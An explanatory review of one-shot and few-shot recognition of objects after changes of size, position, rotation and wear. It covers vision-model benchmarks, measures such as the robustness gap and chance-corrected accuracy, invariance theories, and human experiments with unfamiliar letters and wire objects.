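# One-shot and few-shot recognition of transformed images as a robustness test for vision models

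## Learning from one example and recognising it after it changes

One-shot recognition is the ability to recognise an object, or a kind of object, after a single labelled example. Few-shot recognition allows a handful of examples. Psychologists study both in people and animals, and machine-learning researchers study them in image models. In everyday life the task is harder because the object rarely looks the same the second time. It may be turned, nearer, older or worn.

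In one trial of a test, an observer (a person, an animal or a model) might see a photograph of an unfamiliar clay pot with two uneven handles and a short spout. Two other photographs then replace it, each showing a pot at half the original size and turned 60 degrees about its vertical axis. One is the same pot, and the other is a different pot whose spout sits slightly higher. The observer has to pick the pot that appeared in the first photograph, and guessing succeeds half the time.

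The first photograph is the reference image and the later two are test images. Machine-learning papers call the reference images together the "support set" and a test image a "query". The wrong pot is the distractor, and the difficulty depends largely on how closely it resembles the right one. If the distractor were a bicycle, the trial would test almost nothing. The distractor also has to go through the same change as the right answer, since otherwise the change alone would identify the right answer. Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015) took this precaution in the simulations for *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex*, where both right answers and distractors appeared at every position or angle tested.

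Experimenters can run such a trial on a model in two ways. Many image models turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The experimenter then takes the model's choice to be the test image whose embedding is closest to the reference's. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can receive all three pictures and a written question.

Few-shot papers describe a task as "N-way K-shot" when the model gets K labelled examples of each of N classes and must assign a new image to one of those classes. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) uses "few-shot" only when K is small. A 5-way 1-shot task has five reference images and one test image, and a random guess is right one time in five. The pot trial reverses this arrangement, with one reference and two candidates. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), Vinyals, Blundell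 and colleagues set their tasks in the N-way K-shot form and required that the test classes be kept out of training.

Their results also show how much the choice of wrong answers matters. In 5-way 1-shot tasks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they matched images using features from Inception, a strong classifier of the time. Accuracy was 87.6% when the classes were chosen at random and 59.8% when they were all dogs. The training set for the dog test also contained no dogs, so the choice of classes may not explain the whole drop. Still, matching on raw pixels scored about the same on both tests (42.0% and 41.4%), which suggests that the learned features were less of an advantage on dogs.

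### Recognising a kind and recognising an individual

*HotSpotter* (2025), which describes a system for identifying individual animals by their markings, distinguishes category recognition from instance recognition. Category recognition means deciding which class an image belongs to, and instance recognition means finding the images in a database that match a given image. A child who has seen one picture of a giraffe and recognises the next animal as a giraffe has to ignore the differences between the two, while a zookeeper looking for one particular giraffe has to use those differences. Most N-way K-shot tests involve category recognition, but the pot trial involves instance recognition.

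When the task is to recognise an individual, the distractors can look very similar to the target. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) collects 1,691 photographs of 306 small public statues, many of them near-identical by design, and the task is to find the same physical statue. *IIR-VLM* (2026) tests vision-language models on instance-level tasks with objects, people, faces and pets. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average among the general-purpose models and scored 89.8% on objects.

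Changes of view impair the search for a particular individual more than the search for a category. Leibo and colleagues point out that an individual's appearance often varies more across views than it differs from another individual's. For example, a frontal and a profile photograph of one face can have less in common as images than frontal photographs of two different people. An observer with no prior knowledge of how appearances change could not tell from a single example whether a new image shows the same individual.

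### What can change between the two images

In this literature, a transformation is a change to the image or the object that leaves the object's identity the same. Transformations differ in how much of the information needed to recognise the object after the change is already in the reference image.

Changes of position and size, and in-plane rotation (turning the picture like a steering wheel), only rearrange the image. Anyone with picture-editing software can produce every shifted, resized or tilted version of one photograph of the pot without knowing what a pot is. Leibo and colleagues call such transformations generic, because tolerance to them learned from any objects should carry over to any others. In practice, shrinking also loses detail, starting with the finest, because a picture at half the width and height has a quarter of the pixels.

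Rotation in depth turns the object itself, which hides some surfaces and reveals others. If the pot's second handle was behind the body in the reference photograph, no operation on that photograph can recover its shape. The observer has to infer it from knowledge of similar objects, and can be wrong. A change of lighting poses a related problem because its effect depends on what the surface is made of, which a single photograph may not show.

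Ageing and wear alter the object. The pot chips, its glaze dulls, or a handle breaks off. Among such changes, Schmidt and Fleming (2018), in *Identifying shape transformations from photographs of real objects*, distinguish events such as folding and crumpling, which change only the shape, from events such as burning and rusting, which change both shape and material. They studied the simpler kind, changes to shape alone, and photographed six materials, each folded, bent, crumpled or twisted. Fifteen students asked to name what had happened to each object scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

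That is evidence that people can infer what happened to an object from its shape, but not that they can recognise the same object afterwards. For evidence of recognition, Schmidt and Fleming cite an earlier experiment by Spröte and Fleming in which people identified unfamiliar objects across different degrees of bending. Growth is harder to classify. It follows regular patterns, and viewers are sensitive to them. In an experiment by Pittenger and Todd, which Schmidt and Fleming also cite, most viewers of a sequence of three body drawings described it as growth only when the proportion of head to body changed. An observer who knows the pattern can partly allow for it, but a photograph of a child does not determine what the adult will look like.

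None of this ranks the transformations by difficulty. A fair ranking needs changes of comparable size, but a 30-degree rotation and a halving in size have no common unit. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* (Ratan Murty and Arun, 2017) matched transformations by the total change in pixel brightness they caused. For the ten objects in the study, turning the object 75 degrees in depth changed the image as much, on average, as tilting it by 39.6 degrees or shrinking it to 0.71 of its size.

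They then recorded from 127 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys, an area critical for recognising objects. At that larger level of change, 42% of the neurons kept a significantly similar pattern of preferences among the objects when size or position changed, compared with 28% for either kind of rotation. A standard image network gave the same ordering. In-plane rotation hides no part of the object, yet the neurons tolerated it no better than rotation in depth. A visual system therefore seems not always to make easy use of information that is present in the image.

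### Why the object has to be new

An observer that recognises a coffee mug from every side and at every distance may have a general tolerance to such changes, which applies immediately to anything it sees, or it may simply have stored many views of mugs. Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, call the general tolerance intrinsic invariance and the reliance on stored views example-based invariance. They regard example-based invariance as computationally trivial, since any system with enough memory and training data can have it.

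Both explanations predict success with a familiar object, so only an object that the observer has seen once, in one view, can distinguish between them. Han and colleagues therefore tested people on Korean letters they had never learned, with native Korean readers as a comparison group. Without that group, a failure by the newcomers could mean that the letters were too small or too far from the centre of gaze to make out.

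Their simulations show how testing a network only on familiar objects can hide its difficulty in recognising new ones at different sizes. They trained a convolutional network, the standard type of image network at the time, on handwritten digits in many sizes and positions until it recognised digits regardless of size. On Korean letters, its accuracy across a change of size was above chance but significantly below that of people.

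"Intrinsic" tolerance here means tolerance that works on an object after one exposure. Han and colleagues leave open whether it is hard-wired or develops through early experience. Newness is also a matter of degree. The participants had not seen those particular letters before, but they were familiar with letters in general, and a stranger's face is a new example of a very familiar category. Leibo and colleagues' account predicts that experience with some faces gives approximate tolerance to rotation in depth for other faces, but that this tolerance carries over poorly to objects of a different shape. A good result with unfamiliar faces is therefore weak evidence that a similar result would hold for other unfamiliar objects, such as pots.

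### Two measures

The robustness gap is accuracy on untransformed test images minus accuracy on transformed ones, for the same observer and the same objects. If an observer recognises 95% of pots when the view stays the same and 80% when the pot has turned, the gap is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes errors that the turn didn't cause, such as those due to poor eyesight or a lapse of attention.

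Raw accuracy has a second problem, which is that guessing earns marks. Chance-corrected accuracy rescales the score so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

(a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. An accuracy of 80% becomes (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 on a two-choice test and 0.75 on a five-choice test. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts, applies the formula to each question separately because the number of options varies. A wrong answer subtracts 1 point on a question with two options and 0.25 points on a question with five.

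Correcting for chance can change how good a score looks. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used trials similar to the one with the pots. Each trial showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to find the odd one out. They report rescaled scores of 78.9% for people, 83.0% for VGGT (a model that learns from several views of a scene at once) and 28.5% for DINOv2, a general image model. Because guessing among three options is right about 33% of the time, DINOv2's rescaled 28.5% corresponds to a raw score of about 52%, which makes its performance look much better than it is.

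Neither measure is enough on its own. An observer that guesses throughout has a robustness gap of zero. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models recognise a place from a new viewpoint. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the viewpoint stayed the same, but not when it moved by 45 degrees or more, so they had a wider gap without being any worse at the task. None of the fourteen open-weight models passed 31% on the rotated trials, where chance is 25%; corrected for chance, 31% is a score of 0.08. At a rotation of 135 degrees, the pooled accuracy of all sixteen models was 15%, a corrected score of about −0.13. A score reliably below zero means that something in the wrong answers led the models to choose them, so guessing does not explain it.

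Another weakness of same-different tests is that an observer may favour one answer. Han and colleagues report accuracy for their letters alongside d′, which estimates how well an observer tells the two cases apart regardless of this bias.

### Two lines of benchmarks that rarely met

Few-shot benchmarks test a model on classes absent from its training, such as new animals or the characters in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, but the reference and test images usually come from the same source and look alike in style and quality. Robustness benchmarks use familiar classes and alter the images instead. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, includes as examples CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to small photographs of ten classes, and ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 artistic renditions, cartoons and sketches of 200 classes. ObjectNet,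 another robustness benchmark, shows household objects in unusual poses.

High scores on both would not show that a model has the ability in the pot trial, because it might learn new classes well only when nothing else changed, and tolerate changes only in classes it had seen thousands of times. Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021) tested the two together in *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*. They gave the reference images one corruption, such as noise, and the test images another, such as altered contrast, and kept both the classes and the corruptions out of training.

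With one example per class, their own method scored 64.3% on a set of ImageNet photographs when reference and test images matched in this respect and 40.5% when they did not, a gap of 23.8 points. If the tasks were 5-way, like the one they use as an illustration, the scores corrected for chance are 0.55 and 0.26, so more than half of the performance above chance was lost. The gap varied widely with the material, from 6 points on handwritten characters, where the writer changed, to 52 on small photographs from CIFAR-100. These gaps differ slightly from the definition above because the baseline is a matched pair of images, which may both carry the same corruption.

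Later work has continued to address this problem but has not solved it. *Dual Adversarial Alignment for Realistic Support-Query Shift Few-shot Learning* (2023) also criticises conventional methods for assuming that reference and test images come from one distribution. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) tests a method that uses the test image to adjust its summary of each class. Under combined changes of brightness, contrast and noise, the method was 0.26 points worse than plain averaging of the reference embeddings at medium severity and only 1.02 points better at the highest severity.

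Most of these combined tests alter the image without moving the object, and they test category recognition. Bennequin and colleagues themselves suggest replacing artificial corruptions with real differences between datasets. Turning a pot round or removing a handle departs further from these tests, and the evidence on such changes comes mostly from other kinds of experiment.

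## What theory predicts about generalising from one image

Theories of one-shot recognition differ mainly in where an observer's knowledge of how appearances change comes from.

Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2014), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, conjecture that learners need many examples mainly because the same object can produce many different images. They illustrated this with computer-generated pictures of cars and aeroplanes, using a classifier that matched each new picture to the most similar stored one. When every vehicle had the same position, size, orientation and lighting, the classifier did well after one picture of each kind. When all of these varied freely, it stayed close to guessing even after 20. Cars and aeroplanes are easy to tell apart once they are aligned, so the simulation is weak evidence about objects that look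 alike, such as two similar pots.

They also give a proof for changes of position. Suppose an object can appear anywhere in a window r times as wide and r times as high as the object. A representation that ignores position then cuts the number of examples a simple (linear) classifier needs by a factor of about r², or about 25 when r is five.

### Averaging over transformations

Anselmi and colleagues call such a representation a signature, a list of numbers that stays the same when the image turns or shifts. Their method for constructing it relies on the transformations forming a group. This means that doing one transformation after another always gives a transformation in the group, and that each transformation has an inverse that undoes it. For example, in-plane rotations in steps of 10 degrees form a group with 36 members.

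If I is an image and g is a transformation in a group G, then gI is the transformed image, and the set of all such images is the orbit of I. Two orbits that share even one image are identical, so an observer who could compare whole orbits could tell whether two photographs differ only by a transformation in G. But an observer with one photograph has only one member of its orbit.

The way round this is to transform something else. A template, t, is a stored image of anything at all, such as a teapot. The dot product ⟨I, t⟩ measures how well the image matches it: multiply the two pictures pixel by pixel and add up the results. Turning the pot 10 degrees clockwise and comparing it with an upright teapot gives the same match as leaving the pot alone and turning the teapot 10 degrees anticlockwise. In symbols, with g⁻¹ for the inverse of g:

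⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩

A learner that has stored pictures of the teapot at every angle can therefore work out how a new pot would match the teapot at every angle, from one photograph of the pot. The signature averages those matches:

μ(I) = (1/|G|) Σ η(⟨I, gt⟩), summed over every g in G

Here |G| is the number of transformations in the group, and η is a fixed function that the learner applies to each match before averaging.

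A short proof shows that the transformation does not change the signature. If the pot is turned by some member h of the group, each term ⟨hI, gt⟩ in the new sum equals ⟨I, h⁻¹gt⟩. As g runs through the group, h⁻¹g also takes the value of each member exactly once. The new sum therefore has the same terms in a different order, and μ(hI) = μ(I).

With four quarter-turns, for example, the pot might match the four versions of the teapot with values 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. A quarter-turn of the pot reorders these values to 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, so the average is still 0.325.

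A useful signature must also differ between different objects. Another pot with matches of 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 has the same average, although its largest match is 0.4 instead of 0.7. Anselmi and colleagues therefore use several templates and several functions η, which together record a histogram of the matches. The number of templates needed to estimate the differences among n images to within ε is proportional to log(n/δ)/ε², where δ is the acceptable risk of failure. With δ at 0.01, going from a thousand images to a million raises that number by only 60%. Halving ε quadruples it, so near-identical distractors increase the number of templates needed much more than a long list of objects does.

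Adding templates will never separate two images in the same orbit. In some typefaces, a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a learner that ignores every in-plane rotation cannot tell the two digits apart.

### What 180 views cost

Suppose the pot can appear at 36 in-plane rotations and in five sizes, each 80% of the one before, which makes 36 × 5 = 180 views. A learner that relies on stored views of each object might need all 180, though fewer would probably do because neighbouring views look alike. An invariant learner needs only one photograph of each new pot, but it must first have stored each of its templates in all 180 versions. With 50 templates, that is 9,000 images, which it stores once and reuses for every new pot.

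The guarantee is weaker for size than for rotation. Thirty-six steps of rotation return the pot to its starting orientation, but shrinking it by one step takes it past the end of the stored range. That step replaces 36 of the 180 terms in the sum and leaves the other 144 unchanged. Anselmi and colleagues prove that the signature still holds within a limited range if the 36 old terms and the 36 new ones are all zero, which happens when image and template do not match at all at those relative sizes. The same applies to position. Experiments have to measure how wide the range of sizes is for people.

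The proof shows what a system with enough stored templates could do, but not that any visual system has them. Anselmi and colleagues allow that either evolution or experience could supply the templates. In-plane rotation is the easiest case for the theory, yet the monkey neurons that Ratan Murty and Arun recorded tolerated it no better than rotation in depth. Monkeys may seldom see objects upside down and so store few templates for in-plane rotation, but the recordings do not test that explanation.

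### Borrowing transformations from other classes

Averaging over a group gives every transformation equal weight, which suits handwriting badly because people slant and stretch their letters far more often than they turn them upside down. Miller, Matsakis and Viola (2000), in *Learning from One Example Through Shared Densities on Transforms*, estimated how common each transformation is from characters the learner already knew, then applied the estimate to characters the learner had seen only once. Their opening example is the euro sign, new at the time, which people could recognise in many styles after seeing it once.

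They treat each image as a standard form that some transformation has warped. The transformations they allow are affine, meaning combinations of shifts, rotations, stretches and slants. To recover them they use a procedure they call congealing:

1. Stack many images of one character and look at each pixel position across the stack. If the pixel is white in half the images and black in the other half, its entropy (a measure of disorder) is 1 bit. If it is the same in all of them, its entropy is 0.
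2. Nudge each image slightly by turning, shifting, stretching or slanting it, and keep any nudge that lowers the total entropy.
3. Repeat until the total stops falling. The algorithm holds the average size constant, since otherwise the images could reduce the total by all shrinking.

Each image ends up with a transformation that carries it to the common form, and the inverse of that transformation describes how the writer departed from the form. From the collection of inverses Miller and colleagues estimate a probability density, P(T), over transformations. To classify a new character, the learner looks for the class and the transformation that together make the following product largest:

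P(T) × P(standard form | T, class)

The first factor, the density, matters because aligning images without it can make recognition worse. With 1,000 training images of each digit, a simple matching method scored 92.5%. Aligning the images first reduced the score to 87.3%, because an 8 squeezed to a tenth of its width looks very much like a 1. Adding the density, which makes such a squeeze very improbable, raised the score to 96.4%.

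The one-shot test used transformations taken from 100 images of the letter A. Applying all of them to a single example of each digit produced an artificial training set, and the same transformations also served as the density. Basic matching scored 29.7%, alignment raised this to 60.0%, and the density from the letter A raised it to 89.3%. Corrected for guessing among ten digits, the score rose from 0.22 with basic matching to 0.88 with the density.

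Miller and colleagues picked the single examples by hand as typical specimens, and they acknowledge that this made the task easier. That choice is less likely to explain the gain between methods, since all three used one example per digit. The gain is good evidence that the ways people vary a handwritten A carry over to the ways they vary a 7, but weaker evidence about other kinds of object, because people write letters and digits with the same hands and pens. In *Data Driven Image Models through Continuous Joint Alignment*, Learned-Miller describes congealing for the uneven brightness of magnetic resonance scans, so the approach is not limited to geometric changes.

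### Building the distortions in

*Learning from One and Only One Shot* (Yu, Mineyev and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that has no training before the task and starts with a rule about which distortions are natural. The model treats an image as a painting on a rubber sheet and measures how much the sheet has to deform before one image matches another. It gives a new character the label of the reference image that needs the least distortion.

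The model's distortion measure has two parts. Colour distortion is the difference in pixel values that remains after the sheet has moved and the contrast has adjusted. For each edge of a grid over the sheet, the model also calculates the logarithm of the edge's new length divided by its old length. Canvas distortion is the largest difference in this value between neighbouring edges. Doubling the whole sheet gives every edge the value log 2, so the canvas distortion is zero. Doubling one edge while its neighbour keeps its length gives a distortion of log 2, or about 0.69. Uneven stretching therefore adds canvas distortion, but changes of position, size and in-plane rotation do not.

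Under this measure alone, a 6 could still turn into a 9 without penalty. The search presumably limits such matches, because it starts from the undistorted sheet and moves in small steps. It begins with blurred images and moves only the sheet's four corners, then uses sharper images and a finer grid.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the model reached 80% with one reference image per digit and 90% with four. The 80% is not comparable with Miller and colleagues' 89.3%, because the digits came from different collections and Yu and colleagues used the first image of each digit in the training set instead of choosing a good one.

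They also ran the standard one-shot test on Omniglot, the collection of alphabets, in which each of 400 trials offers 20 characters from one alphabet. The model got 27 trials wrong, or 6.75%, against 4.5% for people. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report on the test, describes the human figure as an upper bound on people's error, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. A program called BPL, which also learned from other alphabets and from records of pen strokes, got 3.3% wrong.

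Yu and colleagues present their rule as a model of innate human knowledge. The scores are compatible with that, but people who take the test have spent years reading handwriting and could have learned such a rule. The experiment does show that a fairly simple account of distortion, with no training data, is enough for near-human accuracy on characters. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) also allows no outside data, and describes deep networks as already close to optimal on one-shot classification. If so, the amount of prior data a system needed is now more informative than its Omniglot score.

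The rubber sheet has so far handled only greyscale characters and doodles, and Yu and colleagues leave photographs and solid objects to future work.

### Predicting errors from the geometry of embeddings

Most current image models don't explicitly represent image changes as a group of transformations or an elastic deformation. Any tolerance they have to such changes is in their embeddings. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) take the embedding as given and ask how many errors a simple learner would make with it.

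The learner averages the embeddings of the reference images in each class, which gives one point per class, and assigns a test image to the class whose point is nearest. With one reference image, the point is just that image's embedding. All the images of a class form a cloud around a centre, and the error depends on the shapes of the two clouds and the distance between them. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the main terms of the formula. For test images that belong to class a when the alternative is class b:

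error = H(SNR)

SNR = ½ [d² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] ÷ √[1/(Dm) + o_b²/m + o_a²]

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. H(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x, so it is 50% at 0, 16% at 1 and 2.3% at 2. The other symbols are:

- m is the number of reference images per class.
- R_a and R_b are the spreads of the two clouds, the typical distance of an image from its class centre.
- d is the distance between the two centres, divided by R_a.
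- D is the effective number of dimensions in which class a varies. It is 25 if the cloud extends equally in 25 directions and not at all in others.
- o_a and o_b measure how far each cloud's variation lies along the line that joins the centres.

If the clouds have equal spread and no variation along that line, the formula reduces to SNR = ½d²√(Dm). With d² = 0.4, D = 25 and one reference image (m = 1), the SNR is ½ × 0.4 × 5 = 1, and the predicted error is 16%. The table changes one thing at a time from this case, except in the last row.

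| Case | SNR | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| One reference image | 1.00 | 16% |
| Four reference images | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| One reference image, four times the dimension | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| One reference image, both spreads doubled | 0.25 | 40% |
| One reference image, o_a² = o_b² = 0.016 | 0.75 | 23% |
| Unlimited reference images, same overlap | 1.58 | 5.7% |

For the same total spread, a cloud that varies in more dimensions is easier to learn from one image. The chance peculiarities of the reference image and the test image rarely point in the same direction when there are many dimensions, so they seldom combine to cause a mistake.

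Doubling the spread of each cloud is one way to picture the effect of transformations. If the photographs of each pot include other angles and distances, and the embedding changes with them, both clouds grow. If the embedding had the invariance that Anselmi and colleagues describe, the clouds would not grow. If turning one pot moves its embedding towards the other pot's so that the clouds overlap, some errors remain however many reference images the learner averages.

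Unequal spreads can also cause errors in one-shot learning. Suppose class b has half the squared spread of class a, with d² and D as before and no overlap. The SNR for class a becomes ½ × (0.4 − 0.5) × 5 = −0.25, and the learner gets 60% of class a's test images wrong, which is worse than guessing. The single reference image of the more variable class tends to lie far from its class centre, so that class's test images are often nearer to the compact class's reference image. A test in which the right answer varies more than the distractor would therefore lower this learner's score for a reason unrelated to how closely the two resemble each other.

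Li and colleagues tested the predictions on pairs of object categories, drawn from 1,000 that were new to a trained network, ResNet50, and on recordings from monkey inferotemporal cortex. The predicted errors agreed well with the measured errors in both cases. The same learner did poorly when it used raw pixels or an untrained network, so one example was enough mostly because ResNet50 had already been trained on other categories.

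Similar accuracy can also come from different geometry. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) analysed brain scans and found that accuracy varied across human visual cortex mainly with the distance between class centres. In most layers of the networks they examined, accuracy varied with dimension.

The theory has two gaps when applied to recognition after a transformation. First, the formula requires measurements of the clouds, which take many images of a class that is supposed to be new. Second, it assumes that reference and test images come from the same cloud. If every reference photograph shows the front of the pot and every test photograph shows the back, the test images have a different centre, and the predicted error no longer applies.

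### Changes that one image does not determine

The group argument fails for rotation in depth, even before the averaging step. Rotations of a solid object form a group, but the proof requires transformations that act on images, so that the image I alone determines the transformed image gI. Two pots that differ only in a handle behind the body give the same photograph I from the front but different photographs after a half-turn, so I does not determine gI.

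Anselmi and colleagues offer an approximation for such cases, which also covers facial expressions and body poses. The learner stores templates of similar objects going through the same change, such as other faces turning, and builds a separate signature around each of several key views. Each signature holds only for angles near its view. The approximation also requires the new object to change in much the same way as the templates.

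For the pot, that means experience of other pots, or of solid objects in general, which a model might get from training on many views of each scene. Even with that experience, an observer can only guess what is on the hidden side. If nine in ten pots with one visible handle have another opposite, an observer who assumes a second handle will be wrong about one such pot in ten, however well it processes the photograph.

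Ageing and wear fail a different requirement because they have no inverse. Suppose a pot passes through five stages from new to badly worn, and a learner averages its template matches over the current stage and all later ones. The average covers five stages when the pot is new but only three when it has reached stage three, so the two signatures will generally differ. To average over all five stages in both cases, the learner would have to reconstruct the new pot from the worn one, but the stump of a handle does not show the handle's original shape. Predicting future wear is also uncertain, because two identical pots can chip in different places.

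Miller and colleagues' approach suggests a way to handle wear, although their version inverts its transformations and covers only affine ones. A learner could estimate from other pots how often rims chip, glazes dull and handles break, then judge how likely it is that the pot in the reference image aged into the one in the test image. That judgement depends on the order of the photographs. If handles often break, a missing handle in the test image is weak evidence of a different pot, but an extra handle is strong evidence because wear does not add handles. A test of wear could therefore give different results when the worn photograph comes first, whereas the group argument predicts no such difference for in-plane rotation.

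## Experiments on people shown an unfamiliar shape once

Han and colleagues tested the range of sizes and positions across which people can recognize a new object, using Korean letters that their participants could not read.

In each trial, a participant looked at a dot for a second, then a Korean letter appeared for 33 milliseconds. Two seconds later a second letter appeared, also for 33 milliseconds, and the participant said whether the two letters were the same. Each of the 27 letters had a fixed distractor, another Korean letter. The flashes were too short for eye movements, so the experimenters knew which part of the visual field each letter fell on.

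### A new size

The smallest letters covered half a degree of the visual field, or about 1 cm on a screen 1.26 metres away. Han and colleagues paired them with letters of 2 degrees and, in a separate block, 5 degrees. Mean accuracy was above 0.85 when the size stayed the same, grew fourfold or shrank fourfold, and above 0.83 when the change was tenfold. Corrected for chance, those figures are 0.70 and 0.66. Neither size change had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Three native Korean readers scored above 0.92 in every condition, so the letters were large enough to make out.

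Only ten people took part. With 27 letters, each person seems to have done nine trials per condition, for a total of 90 answers per condition. With so few answers, a robustness gap of up to about ten percentage points could be due to chance. Each person also did both blocks with the same letters, at least a day apart, so the letters were not entirely new in the second block.

When the size did not change, the matching letters were identical pictures in the same place, which should have made that condition easy and exaggerated any drop in performance when the size changed. Because no clear drop appeared even so, the experiment is good evidence that a tenfold change of size has little effect on people's recognition, though it does not rule out a small one.

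The effect of changing an object's size may also depend on the task. Biederman and Bar (2000), in *Differing views on views*, cite an experiment by Biederman and Cooper on pictures of familiar objects. Changing a picture's size between showings did not reduce the benefit of the first showing when people named the object, but it markedly impaired their judgements of whether they had seen the object before.

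### A new position

Moving the second letter away from the centre of gaze reduced accuracy, especially for small letters. When people first saw the letter at the centre, their accuracy stayed high for 2-degree letters as far as 7 degrees away, but dropped significantly for half-degree letters only 1 degree away. On a plot of letter size against distance, the region where people score above 0.85 is roughly V-shaped and widens as the letters grow.

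Experience with the letters evidently widened the range of positions at which people could recognise them. Native readers scored above 0.85 at the farthest position that the newcomers faced for each letter size. Blur therefore cannot fully explain why newcomers had trouble with small letters away from the centre of gaze, where vision is less sharp.

People also did worse when they first saw a letter off to the side and then had to recognise it at the centre than when the order was reversed. Han and colleagues suggest that people who first see a letter at the centre store it at every level of detail, including blurred versions that can match a later view off to the side. People who first see it off to the side would store only the blurred versions.

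This may explain why some earlier studies found complete tolerance to changes in position and others found very little. According to Han and colleagues, the studies that reported very limited tolerance had taught people the shapes away from the centre of gaze. People rarely learn objects that way outside the laboratory, because they can look directly at them.

Han and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 0.6 when both letters were the same size and at the centre. For the smallest letters, this reduced the group from twelve people to nine. It removed people who could not do the task at all, but also made the remaining group somewhat better than average.

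### Two networks from 2020

Han and colleagues then tested two small networks on the letters. One was the ordinary convolutional network that did worse than people when the letters changed size. The other had the same basic design but received ten crops of each picture, all centred on the same point and each 1.5 times as wide as the last. It applied the same filters to every crop and kept the strongest responses across them, so a letter that doubles in size produces much the same response, but from a wider crop.

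After the same training on digits, the network with scale channels kept its accuracy high when the Korean letters changed size. It also reproduced the V-shaped region, because only its wider, coarser crops reached the edges of the picture. The ordinary network's accuracy, unlike people's, did not fall with distance from the centre.

Han and colleagues tried several versions of the network with scale channels and reported the one that best matched the human results. For each condition, they also chose the cut-off between "same" and "different" that gave the highest accuracy. The match shows that built-in scale channels can produce the human pattern, but it is weaker evidence that human vision uses such channels.

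The experiment tested small networks from 2020, so its result does not predict how a large model trained on varied photographs would do. Its ordinary network had four main layers and had trained only on digits, yet it still scored above chance. The university's press account, MIT News' *Bridging the gap between human and machine vision*, claims that state-of-the-art classifiers would fail a test of this kind, but the experiment did not show this.

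### Tilting the picture

In-plane rotation slows people down more than it causes mistakes. *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* (Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr, 1994) describes an experiment in which 17 people learned unfamiliar wire objects from a single view and then sorted briefly shown pictures into two classes. They made almost no errors when the picture was rotated in the plane or the object was stretched or sheared in depth, but many more when the object was rotated in depth.

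The extra time people need to recognise a rotated shape depends on the shape. *Rotating objects to recognize them* (Tarr, 1995) reviews a study by Shinar and Owen in which people learned new polygons at one orientation, then judged whether tilted polygons were familiar. At first, the time they took depended on the polygon's orientation, but this effect disappeared with practice. In a study by Eley, people took equally long at every orientation to recognise letter-like shapes that each contained a telltale feature, such as a small closed curve in one corner.

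### Rotation in depth: stored views

In the 1990s psychologists disagreed about how people recognise an object that has been rotated in depth. On one account, people store an object as a collection of views, each essentially a flat picture, and recognise a new view by how close it is to the stored ones.

Much of the evidence came from experiments with thin wire objects that looked like bent paper clips. In *Psychophysical support for a two-dimensional view interpolation theory of object recognition*, Bülthoff and Edelman (1992) tested how well people generalise from familiar to unfamiliar views. People first saw a target from two directions 75 degrees apart on a horizontal circle around it. They then judged whether single pictures showed the target or a similar object. Bülthoff and colleagues report mean error rates of 9.4% for views between the two learned directions, 17.8% for views elsewhere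 on the same circle and 26.9% for views above or below it.

If people had built a complete three-dimensional model of the wire, all three kinds of view should have been about equally easy. During training, the viewpoint swung 15 degrees to either side of each direction, and the movement gave an impression of solid shape, so people who saw only one still picture would presumably have done worse.

Missing depth information caused some of the errors. In a related experiment, adding a sense of depth by giving each eye its own image reduced the mean error rate from 14.0% to 8.1%. Errors still depended on how far the test view was from the learned ones.

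Tarr's experiments used objects built from cubes, all with similar parts in different arrangements. According to Bülthoff and colleagues, people learned to name three or four of these objects from one viewpoint. At first, they named an object more slowly and less accurately the further it was rotated from that viewpoint. After long practice at particular viewpoints, rotation made almost no difference to their speed or accuracy.

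Tarr then tested people on viewpoints they had not practised. Naming times and error rates again rose with distance from the nearest practised viewpoint, by about as much as at the start. The invariance people gained from practice was therefore example-based.

### Rotation in depth: parts

On the rival account, people describe an object by its simple parts, which Biederman calls geons, and how they fit together, as in "a vertical cylinder on a tilted wedge". Geons differ from one another in their non-accidental properties, which stay much the same as the object turns. For example, people can tell whether an edge is straight or curved from almost any direction. Metric properties, such as the length of a part or the angle at which two parts meet, change in the image with every turn.

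*Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001) describes an experiment by Biederman and Gerhardstein that added such parts to bent paper clips. They replaced the middle segment of each of ten line-drawn clips with a different geon, which made the clips look like charm bracelets. Rotation then slowed responses less, with a 60-degree turn adding only 12 milliseconds (a rate of 5,000 degrees per second). With plain clips, people made so many errors that response times meant little.

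Tarr and Bülthoff objected that people who know they will see only ten objects can watch for one distinctive part. They argued that this part would not be enough to identify an object in a world where many objects have cylinders and wedges. Biederman replied that people normally recognise things by looking for distinctive parts, and that they do so without knowing the alternatives.

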